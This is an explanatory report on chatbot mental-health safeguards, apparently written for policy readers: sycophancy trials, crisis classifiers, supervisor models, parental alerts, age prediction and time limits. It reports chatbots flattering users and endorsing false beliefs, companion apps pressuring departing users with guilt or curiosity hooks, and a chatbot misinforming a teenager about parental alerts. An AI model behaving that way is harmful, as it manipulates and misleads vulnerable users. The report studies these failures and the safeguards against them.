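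The trial found no sign that the main effects of sycophancy varied with the strength of people's social networks, how agreeable they were or how far they already trusted AI advice. That favours changing the model for everyone over trying to identify who needs protection. However, the trial did not specifically recruit people with psychosis or in a suicidal crisis, and the effects could be different for them.

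Letting users choose their chatbot would probably lose much of the benefit. In another experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one to continue with. They said it understood them best, but not that its advice was more useful. Participants weren't told which chatbot was which, so the experiment doesn't show what people would choose if they knew that one was built to agree.

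### Whether a chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to give warmer answers. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, with the largest increases when users expressed vulnerability. The warmer models were also about 40% more likely to endorse a user's false belief, according to a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026).

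The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes how researchers created warmer answers. Their instructions were to add empathy, reassurance and the tone of a trusted friend, and to validate the user's feelings, while keeping every fact unchanged. A model that learns to validate feelings may come to validate the beliefs behind them, which would be particularly dangerous for someone with delusions.

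This experiment measured the model's answers rather than their effect on people, and two other findings suggest that warmth doesn't have to do so much damage. In one of the experiments with imaginary disputes, Cheng and colleagues gave 804 people replies that were either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The content of the replies affected whether people felt in the right or wanted to make amends, but the style made no significant difference. Kirk and colleagues found that their friendlier settings left most measures of knowledge and reasoning within 2–5% of the unaltered model's, even though sycophancy rose.

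These results are consistent if tone is fairly harmless in itself but hard to change without changing what the model says. A company could then keep a friendly manner if it tested the friendly version separately for sycophancy and false reassurance. That would address bad advice but not attachment, which rose in Kirk's trial when the chatbot acted like a friend.

### Pressure at the moment of leaving

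Some companion chatbots pressure users to stay when they try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps for this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. In 200 trials per app, an AI model played a user who exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The companion replied with emotional pressure in 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental well-being, never did, so the pressure is avoidable. The audit can't show whether the other companies intended it.

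The team tested whether the pressure to stay works by having 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Each participant received one of six replies at random and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
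| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 |
| Role-play of physically holding the user back | 63 | 1.59 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 |
| A plea not to be abandoned | 42 | 0.93 |

Every form of pressure kept people in the conversation longer than the plain goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, evidently refers to the number of messages. The largest increase in time was about sixfold, or 82 seconds. The hint worked by making people curious, and the other tactics worked partly by making them angry, so that they wrote back to object. Enjoyment was not the reason they stayed. In a sample of conversations that continued after the pressure, three-quarters of users repeated that they wanted to leave.

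The experiment shows that one line of text can override a decision to leave. An 82-second delay is not an injury, and the experiment did not measure sleep, dependence or distress, but the effect matters more for someone trying to stop at two in the morning than for a paid volunteer. Replacing that line with a plain goodbye removes a small hazard completely and takes away little that users value. Of all the changes in these experiments, it has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks.

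Companies also have some commercial reason to make the change. In the team's final experiment, the tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. These effects were strongest for needy or coercive replies. Hinting that the chatbot had more to say drew few complaints but kept people chatting longest, so companies have the least commercial reason to drop the most effective tactic.

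### Design changes compared with warnings

None of these trials compared a design change with a warning. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to either a safer chatbot or the usual chatbot with a warning and measured the same outcome in both groups. The claim that design changes protect users better than warnings has therefore not been tested directly on chatbots. The evidence for it comes from the workplace and bridge studies, and from separate trials of design changes and of warnings.

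The closest thing to a test is one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which gave 801 people either a sycophantic reply or one that disagreed with them. An AI wrote all the replies, but participants were told that theirs came from either a person or an AI. The sycophantic replies made people feel 1.55 points more in the right. Labeling a reply as human or AI had no significant effect on this outcome, and did not significantly change the effect of sycophancy.

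This supports the hierarchy's order only weakly, because the disclosure "An AI wrote this" doesn't suggest that the advice might be biased. A notice that chatbots tend to take the user's side might work better. In the same experiment, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, so a warning that made them doubt its objectivity could plausibly reduce the effect. Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that most people picked the sycophantic chatbot after briefly trying all three, also want researchers to test warnings, though they expect prevention to depend mainly on changes to the model.

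A proper comparison would need four groups: the ordinary chatbot, the ordinary chatbot with a warning, a less sycophantic chatbot, and a less sycophantic chatbot with a warning. If the less sycophantic chatbot alone improved an outcome by 0.2 SD, as in the three-week trial, and the warning alone improved it by 0.1 SD, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kirk and colleagues had about 400 at each setting. A university team would struggle to pay for a trial that large, but a company with millions of users could run one in a few weeks.

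## Engineering guards that detect a crisis and interrupt the conversation

Even a chatbot that never flatters anyone will have some users who are suicidal when they open the app. Engineering guards leave the chatbot available to everyone but check conversations for signs of danger and step in when they find them, much as an interlock stops a machine when someone opens its cover. Detecting a crisis is harder than detecting an open cover, because the guard has to infer a person's state of mind from what they type.

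### From detection to response

A guard usually starts with a crisis classifier, which reads the user's latest message, and preferably the earlier ones too, and scores how likely the user is to be in danger. If the score passes the company's threshold, the guard responds. Some products need no separate classifier because the company has trained the chatbot to recognise a crisis and answer differently. ChatGPT's helpline referrals work like this, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*.

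The guard can respond in several ways, which differ in who has to act next. It can change the chatbot's reply, either by adding instructions or by passing the message to another model, as ChatGPT's routing does. It can also end the session, though that leaves the user without anyone to talk to. Neither response requires the user to do anything. The guard can bring in a person, if the company has someone trained and available. Or it can show only a helpline number, which is a warning and leaves the user to act.

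ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in the UK and an online directory of helplines elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, the company has since worked with ThroughLine to add local helplines that people can message with one click. This should help somewhat, since people obey warnings more often when doing so takes little effort. OpenAI also describes sending some conversations to human reviewers, but these are from users who plan to harm others. Some services can alert a parent or trusted contact, which is an administrative control because someone must set up the alert and then respond to it.

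### Why most alarms are false

Suicidal crises are rare among a chatbot's users, so even an accurate guard will mostly flag people who are not in one. Suppose that a service has 1,000,000 weekly users and that 1,500 of them are at risk, matching OpenAI's figure of 0.15%. Its guard has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the people at risk, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it does not flag 99% of everyone else. (Both the sensitivity and the specificity are invented.) The guard flags 1,425 of the 1,500 people at risk, but it also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people, so only about one flag in eight is correct.

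The company can move the threshold, but doing so increases either false alarms or missed crises. The table shows three possible settings for the same guard, again with invented accuracy figures.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | At risk and flagged | At risk and missed | Not at risk but flagged | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 99% | 95% | 1,485 | 15 | 49,925 | 1 in 35 |
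| Middle | 95% | 99% | 1,425 | 75 | 9,985 | 1 in 8 |
| High | 80% | 99.9% | 1,200 | 300 | About 1,000 | Just over half |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 225 more people at risk, with about 40 false alarms for each. Lowering it again, from middle to low, finds only 60 more, with about 670 false alarms for each.

Whether 50,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the system responds to them. Showing a helpline number to 50,000 people who don't need it wastes a few seconds of their time and may annoy some of them. Ending 50,000 conversations, or sending the police to 50,000 homes, would do serious harm. A company could therefore use a low threshold for a gentle response and a high one for anything drastic.

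The number of flags also makes human help expensive. At the middle threshold, the guard raises 11,410 flags a week. If a trained person spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 950 hours, or 24 full-time staff. A service with 800 million weekly users would need about 19,000. Having a second model check each flag would be much cheaper. If that model kept 95% of the correct flags and dismissed 90% of the false ones, about 1,350 correct flags and 1,000 false ones would remain. This assumes that the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

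A sensitivity of 95% is also optimistic. OpenAI's estimate covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so the figure of 1,500 excludes people who conceal their thoughts. Even clinicians who meet such people often judge them safe. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk.

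### Whether people act on helpline messages

No published study appears to have counted how many chatbot users contact a helpline after seeing its number. Companies could count how many users press the helpline button, but no public figures seem to exist for that either. The available evidence comes from surveys and is discouraging.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to 89% of the participants, and nearly all of those thought chatbots should do so. But these suggestions had no detectable link with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% interval 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were linked to higher odds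 of contacting someone the user trusted (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49). These suggestions were also more closely linked to contacting a professional than professional referrals were.

These are correlations, and causation could run the other way. Someone with close friends may mention them to the chatbot, which then suggests calling one. The interval for professional referrals also includes a worthwhile benefit. Still, the survey gives companies a reason to test messages that suggest contacting someone the user knows as well as a helpline.

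For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. Many took other steps that clinicians would encourage: 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend or relative, and 22% tried a coping technique that the chatbot had suggested. The sample was small and recruited through a mental health charity, and only four people described active suicidal thoughts, so the study can't show how people in the most danger respond.

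Participants' reasons for using a chatbot help explain why a phone number may not be enough. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 62% had not wanted to burden or worry another person, and 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to watch him if a hospital admitted her. Ajmani and colleagues suggest that chatbots should prepare people to seek help, for example by working out with them whom they could call and what they might say, but accept that this may not suit someone who needs help immediately.

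The helpline signs in the New Forest had much better results, with deaths falling by two-thirds. One possible reason is that someone alone in a car park may have nobody else to talk to, whereas a chatbot user is already in a conversation and may prefer to continue it.

### Trigger words and indirect language

McDermid and colleagues at the University of York have adapted the hierarchy of controls to AI systems in general, with five ranks. One of their examples is a triage chatbot, which helps decide how urgently a patient needs care. If the patient uses trigger words, the chatbot stops and connects them to a human.

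This guard's fixed list of words is easy to inspect and test, and the patient reaches a person without having to look up a number or decide to call it. But the list can't reliably distinguish people in danger from everyone else. "I wish I could go to sleep and never wake up" contains no obvious trigger word, and adding "sleep" to the list would stop every conversation about insomnia. Including "kill" would catch some people in danger, but also anyone who says that their boss will kill them for being late.

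Language models do much better with sentences like that one, which Nepal, Heo and colleagues used in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, using opening statements that ranged from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of the conversations.

Less direct statements are harder to detect. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit suicidal statements but only 51.9% of implicit ones. In another study they cite, recognizing the signs of suicide risk required cultural knowledge, and GPT-4o referred to the risk in 8.3% of its responses and GPT-5 in 41.7%. A word list would probably have missed nearly all of these signs, but it could still be a useful backup because it is unlikely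 to fail on exactly the same messages as a language model.

### Distress that emerges over a long conversation

Many people mention their troubles while asking about something else. Peart and colleagues tested whether chatbots detect this. With three mental health support workers in London, they wrote an everyday conversation of 21 user messages, on subjects such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. They then added five signs of either depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. For depression, the user mentioned poor sleep, poor appetite, low motivation, trouble concentrating and withdrawal from other people. One version had all five signs in the last message, and the other had one sign in every fifth message.

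Two of the support workers decided what kind of reply each scenario needed, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside. The table shows how often each model's last reply met that standard.

| Model | All signs in the last message | Signs spread over the conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
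| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected nearly the same response when the signs were spread out, but four of the six models responded far more weakly. Grok 4.3 ignored the distress entirely in 57% of those conversations, up from 1%. GPT-5.5 did better than its 3% implies, because it at least suggested support in 71% of those conversations, though usually less firmly than the support workers wanted.

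The researchers graded only the last reply, so a model that had suggested help earlier and didn't repeat the suggestion could score badly. A Claude model did the grading and two Claude models scored best, but one of the researchers graded 80 replies separately and agreed closely with the Claude model's grades. The researchers also tested the models without the extra instructions and classifiers that a finished product may have. These limits make the exact percentages uncertain, but the drop from 59% to 3% is too large to dismiss.

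Both versions of the conversation were equally long, so the drop came from spreading out the signs. Length may cause a further problem. Peart and colleagues note that OpenAI has admitted its protections may weaken in long exchanges. Real conversations can run to thousands of messages. A classifier that reads one message at a time cannot add up weak signs. One that keeps a running assessment could, but developers need long test conversations to find out whether it does. The University of Oxford has developed an automated audit for this purpose, SIM-VAIL, which tracks how risks develop over many exchanges.

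A chatbot's own role may also drift. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which language models took on more responsibility and more professional roles over long conversations about mental health. Developers might prevent this by keeping the model's character steady internally, for example with the steering vector that Kirk and colleagues used to adjust intimacy. It held up better than written instructions when simulated users asked for a different manner. However, a chatbot with a steady manner could still miss a crisis.

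### Models that supervise other models

A company can also leave the chatbot unchanged and use a second model to monitor it. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) presents a supervisor of this kind called SHIELD. It checks the companion's behaviour for problems such as encouraging over-attachment, using guilt to prolong a conversation or discouraging human relationships. When it finds one, it produces a warning message. SHIELD is one of the few guards aimed at dependence instead of an immediate crisis.

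The researchers gave 100 invented prompts to five models. One researcher, who had experience as a psychotherapist, judged 64 of the 498 replies inappropriate. SHIELD flagged 38 of those 64, a sensitivity of 59%. It also flagged 22 of the 434 acceptable replies, for a specificity of 95%.

SHIELD reportedly cut inappropriate content by 50% to 79%, depending on the model. The highest figure was for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, where SHIELD flagged 11 of 14 inappropriate replies. It also wrongly flagged about 16% of that model's acceptable replies, the highest false-alarm rate of the five models. The prompts were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so about 13% of all replies were inappropriate. If 1% of replies were inappropriate in ordinary use, only about one flag in ten would be correct. Each test was a single prompt and reply, which is a poor test of a hazard that builds up over weeks.

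Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a more ambitious guard on whole conversations. A small classifier, tuned to miss as few risks as possible, reads each message and everything before it. When it flags a message, a second model checks whether the danger is current and real rather than a figure of speech or an account of the past. If the second model confirms the risk, the guard gives the chatbot instructions before it replies. For example, if the signs are ambiguous, the chatbot should ask a clarifying question first.

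The team had a language model play 200 patients, whose stories drew on real online posts, and generated 662 conversations with and without the guard. Five psychologists judged the conversations without knowing which ones used the guard. The guard detected 92% of the conversations that contained a risk and left alone 85% of those that did not. With the guard, the estimated chance of a proper response rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. The psychologists did not think the guard damaged the chatbot's rapport with the patient. Detection was no worse in longer conversations, although the longest group started at only 19 turns.

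This is the best evidence that a guard can improve a chatbot's response to a crisis as well as detect one. It comes mostly from employees of Sword Health, a digital health company, and all the patients were simulated. Three-quarters of the test conversations contained a risk, whereas perhaps 0.15% of users show one in a given week. At the lower rate, with a specificity of 85%, fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. The real proportion would probably be much higher, because the safe conversations in the test were also about mental health, and most ordinary chats are easier to recognize as safe. A false alarm also does less harm here than in a system that ends the session, since the user may notice only an extra question.

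McDermid and colleagues warn that a chatbot and its guard can fail in the same way if both use the same model. Areias's guard carries some of this risk, because GPT-5-chat checks the flags even when GPT-5-chat is also the chatbot. If it misclassifies a real threat as a figure of speech, it may dismiss the classifier's flag and then write a careless reply. The two chatbots scored almost the same, so there is no obvious sign that this happened often, but the study was not designed to look for it. A company could reduce the risk by using a checker from another developer, though models trained on similar text may still make some of the same mistakes.

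### How the guards compare with a good machine guard

NIOSH lists five features of the most effective engineering controls. Software guards have some of them, depending on how the company builds them.

| Feature of a good engineering control | Software guards |
| --- | --- |
| It is part of the original design | Possible, but OpenAI and Character.AI added important safeguards after launch |
| It blocks the hazard before it reaches the person | Yes, if it changes the reply before the user sees it; no, if it only adds a warning |
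| Users cannot modify or interfere with it | Partly, because users may be unable to turn it off but their choice of words affects whether it works |
| It needs little action from the user | Yes for a changed reply, no for a helpline message |
| It does not interfere with the work | Often not, because a false alarm can interrupt a harmless conversation |

On these criteria, the guard that Areias and colleagues tested is a fairly good engineering control. SHIELD is weaker because it produces a warning, and a helpline message is weaker still because the user has to contact someone.

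### When the interruption does harm

A guard that stops a conversation abruptly can hurt a person it has correctly identified as being in crisis. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and propose a "compassionate completion standard" instead. Their paper is conceptual, so it does not show how often the harm occurs, but some users describe it. One person in the study by Ajmani and colleagues became frustrated because the chatbot mostly kept telling them to call a helpline, and they went to sleep without calling. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people who more often received generic or repetitive replies also reported more bad outcomes, though the replies may not have been the cause.

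Survey participants also ranked six ways a chatbot could respond to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves. Their favourite was to acknowledge what the person had said and then show crisis resources. They disagreed most about connecting the user to a human immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% last. People with suicidal thoughts in the past year were less keen on referrals and handoffs than those without. Someone in a crisis may reject help that would save their life, so this preference doesn't make handoffs wrong, but it suggests that forcing one could lead some of the people most at risk to hide their thoughts the next time.

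A guard that refers users to outside help must also handle refusals. After the first referral, Nepal and colleagues had the simulated user decline help up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten. In all five comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner. Chatbots that stopped sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support, which could increase dependence.

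Repeating a phone number ten times seems a poor response, as does dropping the subject after one refusal. Suicide prevention courses teach laypeople to find out what is keeping someone from getting help and to work through it with them. Of the chatbots' 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 asked what was standing in the way.

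## Administrative controls such as age checks, parental controls and time limits

Administrative controls work only if people apply them. Even when software recognises a crisis, a person may still need to act on it. For a chatbot, the people who apply these controls are mostly parents, friends and the company's reviewers. OpenAI now has controls that rely on all three groups, and a child-safety organisation has tested several of them.

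### OpenAI's controls for teenagers

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can manage some of the teenager's settings. In August 2026 the company added ChatGPT for Teens, a mode it switches on for any user it believes is aged 13 to 17, even if no parent is involved. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language with these users, encourage them to depend on it or imply that it has feelings.

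The table shows whose action each measure depends on. Most of the details come from OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

| Measure | Who must set it up | If nobody does | Who must respond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linked accounts | A parent or teenager sends an invitation and the other accepts | No link | Nobody |
| Limits on sensitive content | Nobody | On | Nobody |
| Quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable | A linked parent, or the teenager if there is no link | Off | Nobody |
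| Alerts to parents | Parent and teenager, by linking accounts | No alerts | OpenAI's reviewers, then the parent |
| Age prediction | Nobody | On | Any adult whom it mistakes for a minor |
| Trusted Contact, for adults only | The user nominates someone, who must accept | Off | OpenAI's reviewers, then the contact |

The content limits come closest to an engineering guard, because they are on from the start and the teenager cannot turn them off. Controls that require linked accounts are easier to remove, because either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI then notifies the parent, but the parent loses control of the settings and receives no more alerts. All the teen protections end once OpenAI identifies the user as 18.

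The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (October 2026) describes a test of more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them sent before the new mode launched. The institute is part of Common Sense Media and discloses that its funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates. Before and after the launch, ChatGPT refused requests for romantic or sexual role-play, although it sometimes answered as a partner when the romance was only implied. When testers treated it as a friend, most of its replies after the launch were much the same as those before it. For example, it agreed to talk all night but added a note about the importance of sleep. Even when OpenAI correctly identifies users as teenagers, they therefore get less protection from emotional dependence than from sexual content.

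### How many families take part

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many families have linked accounts. Torney and Radesky listed that number among their open questions in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* in August 2026. They think experience with social media shows that parental controls do little for most families, who find them confusing or never switch them on.

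Figures from other products support their scepticism. By the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Social Media Today. The Washington Post's *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them* added that child-safety experts inside Meta, Instagram's owner, had long warned against relying on such features. Parents' own accounts of controls in general are more favourable, but fewer than half of parents make full use of them, according to research reported by Greenfield (2025) in *Parents are worried about their kids’ smartphone use*.

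Low uptake can matter more than a flaw in the software. Suppose 10% of families link their accounts and the alerts catch 90% of crises. The alerts would then reach the parents of only nine in every 100 teenagers in crisis. Perfect detection would raise that to ten, while doubling the number of linked families would raise it to 18. The real figure depends on which families link their accounts. Worried parents may be more likely to do so, which would help, but the parents of neglected teenagers rarely will.

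### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

An alert has to pass through several steps before it protects anyone. Software flags a conversation, a trained reviewer decides whether the concern is serious, and OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or push notification. The parent then has to see the message and respond well. Alerts originally covered self-harm. OpenAI extended them in July 2026 to accounts it bans over violent activity, and in August to signs of disordered eating.

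The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the alerts on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent account. Testers played four teenagers who spoke explicitly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, in sessions lasting from under five minutes to an hour. None of the sessions produced an alert.

OpenAI sent four alerts in total for the accounts that the institute used for weeks. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, the institute sent 990 prompts from one account, including 541 that psychiatrists had judged in advance to warrant crisis resources. OpenAI sent two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, the institute sent 450 prompts from another account, and OpenAI sent two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the relevant subject.

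The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI instead said that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours. This explains only part of the result, because some accounts that produced no alerts had been linked for longer. The institute does not say how many of those accounts had been linked for more or less than three hours. The accounts that did produce alerts had been linked for longer and also had a longer history of crisis messages. A better test would introduce a single crisis into accounts that had been linked for months and used only for homework, a situation many real teenagers would be in.

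A faster response is possible. When the institute tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. ChatGPT has far more users, most of whom don't use it for mental health support, so false alarms are a much bigger problem. Even so, a parent who links accounts in the evening because of an emergency cannot count on an alert that night.

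OpenAI's alerts also leave out information that parents might need. They give the type of concern and some guidance but no transcript, and those the institute received did not give the time of the conversation. Withholding the transcript protects the teenager's privacy, but including the time would reduce that privacy very little and would help a parent judge how urgent the matter is.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adult users nominate one other adult to receive alerts about them. The contact must accept within a week. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A reviewer then decides whether to send the alert.

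The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues gives some support for involving a friend or relative. But most of those surveyed confided in a chatbot to avoid burdening anyone, and people with that motive may be reluctant to name a contact. They would also have to name one before a crisis.

### Staff review and emergency services

OpenAI had earlier said that human reviewers assess users who plan to harm others. Its reviewers now also assess possible self-harm in teenagers' linked accounts and in accounts with a trusted contact. OpenAI says the team is small and specially trained, and aims to review trusted-contact cases in under an hour. In its announcements, the company doesn't say how many reviewers there are, what their training covers or how often they decide against sending an alert.

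The reviewers' workload could be large. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of all users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If the same rate applied to users under 18, that would be 150,000 teenagers. If a tenth of them had linked accounts, reviewers would have 15,000 real cases a week. At five minutes each, these would take about 31 full-time staff. With seven false flags for every correct one, as in the earlier example of a guard, the work would take about 250.

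A small team could handle that number only if software first discarded most of the flags. Such filtering might explain some of the missing alerts in the institute's test, but OpenAI has not published enough to show whether it does. Human review also reduces the teenager's privacy, because a stranger at the company may read a conversation that the teenager's parents cannot see.

OpenAI said in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it was still working out when to contact emergency services, for example if someone's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. Its current help page tells parents to call emergency services themselves if they believe the teenager faces an immediate threat. A factory's emergency plan names the person who makes that call, but a parent who is asleep or travelling may not know that a call is needed.

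Teenagers also need to know the procedure. In one of the institute's tests, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it would not contact parents, even though the account was linked and alerts were switched on. A teenager who believes this and then learns that OpenAI has alerted a parent may stop confiding in chatbots or switch to an unlinked account.

### How companies estimate age

An age check determines whether every other age-based control reaches the right person. The simplest kind asks for a date of birth, which a child can make up. The most demanding kind asks for an identity document. Face scans fall between the two, as does age prediction, in which software looks for signs of youth in how someone uses the service.

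OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* announced its age-prediction system in January 2026. The system uses how long the account has existed, the times of day the person is active, their patterns of use and the age they have stated. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of their conversations. Character.AI announced a similar system along with its ban on open-ended chat for minors, combining its own age model with outside tools, including those of Persona, an identity-checking company. Character.AI does not appear to have published error rates.

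OpenAI's age-check system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder in March 2026. Among 100 million minors, that error rate would leave 12 million without the teen protections. The figure became public because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic content, which it has since postponed indefinitely. The system may have improved since the report.

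The Youth AI Safety Institute got a worse result. Its testers registered three accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about subjects such as middle-school homework, puberty and needing lifts from parents. OpenAI never moved the accounts into teen mode, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot repeated that age. If the system had an independent 12% chance of missing each minor, it would miss all three about 0.2% of the time. The real miss rate may be higher for new accounts registered to adults, but a week of scripted use may also lack signals that a real teenager's account would give.

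The opposite error puts adults in teen mode. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from these adults but gave no error rate. Even a low rate would affect many people because most users are adults. If ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, 900 million of them adults, a false-alarm rate of 5% (an invented figure) would put 45 million adults in teen mode. The system would correctly place 88 million of the 100 million minors there, so about a third of the people in teen mode would be adults.

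Mistaking a minor for an adult is a more serious error than mistaking an adult for a minor. An adult in teen mode can keep using ChatGPT with some restrictions or prove their age to remove them, while a minor whom the system misses gets none of the extra protection. This is a good argument for defaulting to teen mode when a user's age is uncertain, as OpenAI said in 2025 that it would. But this reduces the privacy of adults who want the restrictions removed, because they must send Persona a live selfie, an identity document or both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age.

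Age prediction doesn't require identity documents, but it involves analysing every user's behaviour. Users who object can stop the analysis by verifying their age, if their account allows it, but this means giving up another kind of privacy. Face estimation may be more accurate. Ambrose cites a "positive rate" of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds from Yoti, another age-checking company, but doesn't explain what counts as a positive result or how many adults the software mistakes for children, so the figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 12%.

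### Time limits that lock and limits that users can dismiss

A time limit reduces exposure and leaves the hazard as it was. How much it reduces exposure depends partly on who can override it.

TikTok, the video app, set a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers, who could continue past it by entering a passcode, according to KEYT, a local broadcaster. In TikTok's own experiment, the limit reduced average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or by about 1.4%. These figures are from internal documents cited in a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky, and became public in 2024.

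The suit also alleges that TikTok did not aim to reduce use. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reported that the company measured the tool's success by whether media coverage improved public trust in the platform. The complaint says TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if use fell by more than 10%, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. These are one side's allegations, and an average can hide a larger effect on the teenagers who saw the prompt. Still, a 90-second reduction is so small that a chatbot company would need good evidence before claiming that a similar prompt protects anyone.

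ChatGPT has one time limit that blocks use and another that only changes the default mode. During quiet hours, the app shuts down and shows a message saying that the parent has set them. The institute found one way around this, but otherwise the teenager could not open a chat. During study hours, new chats start in a tutoring mode. Testers could leave that mode in one step, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment they gave it.

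Quiet hours are therefore stronger once they are in place, like the two-hour cap that Character.AI imposed on minors before its ban. But they are off until someone schedules them, so they protect less than even a weak default in families that never open the settings. The institute tested whether the lock worked but did not measure whether teenagers slept more or became less dependent. A lock on ChatGPT also doesn't stop anyone from opening another chatbot, and it removes the crisis referral along with the conversation unless the locked screen shows a helpline number.

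### The case for leaving it to parents

Ambrose argues for this level of the hierarchy because families differ. Some children can use a feature safely and others can't, and parents know how mature their own child is and how closely an adult is supervising them. A law or a company has to set one rule for everyone, and may block a conversation about sexual orientation because it counts as "sexual". Ambrose would have parents decide on time limits, content filters, rewards and even how much a chatbot may flatter their child, and would teach children to understand the technology better.

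Ambrose also proposes a "child flag", a setting that parents could turn on when they first set up a phone or computer. The device would then signal to apps and websites that the user is a child, and services with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content if it is on. Adults would not have to prove anything, and companies would not need to collect more personal data. In Ambrose's view, universal identity checks require both and also exclude adults who have no identity document.

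The flag deals with part of the uptake problem because parents make one decision per device instead of one per app. A parent who has never heard of Character.AI could still protect a child from it. But the flag would miss children who use an adult's device or whose parents never turn the flag on. It would also do little about dependence unless lawmakers treated companionship itself as age-restricted, since a conversation can encourage dependence without containing any restricted content.

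One of Ambrose's objections to time limits set by law is that children can evade them by opening more accounts or borrowing someone else's. This objection applies equally to limits set by parents, which fit the family better but are no harder to evade.

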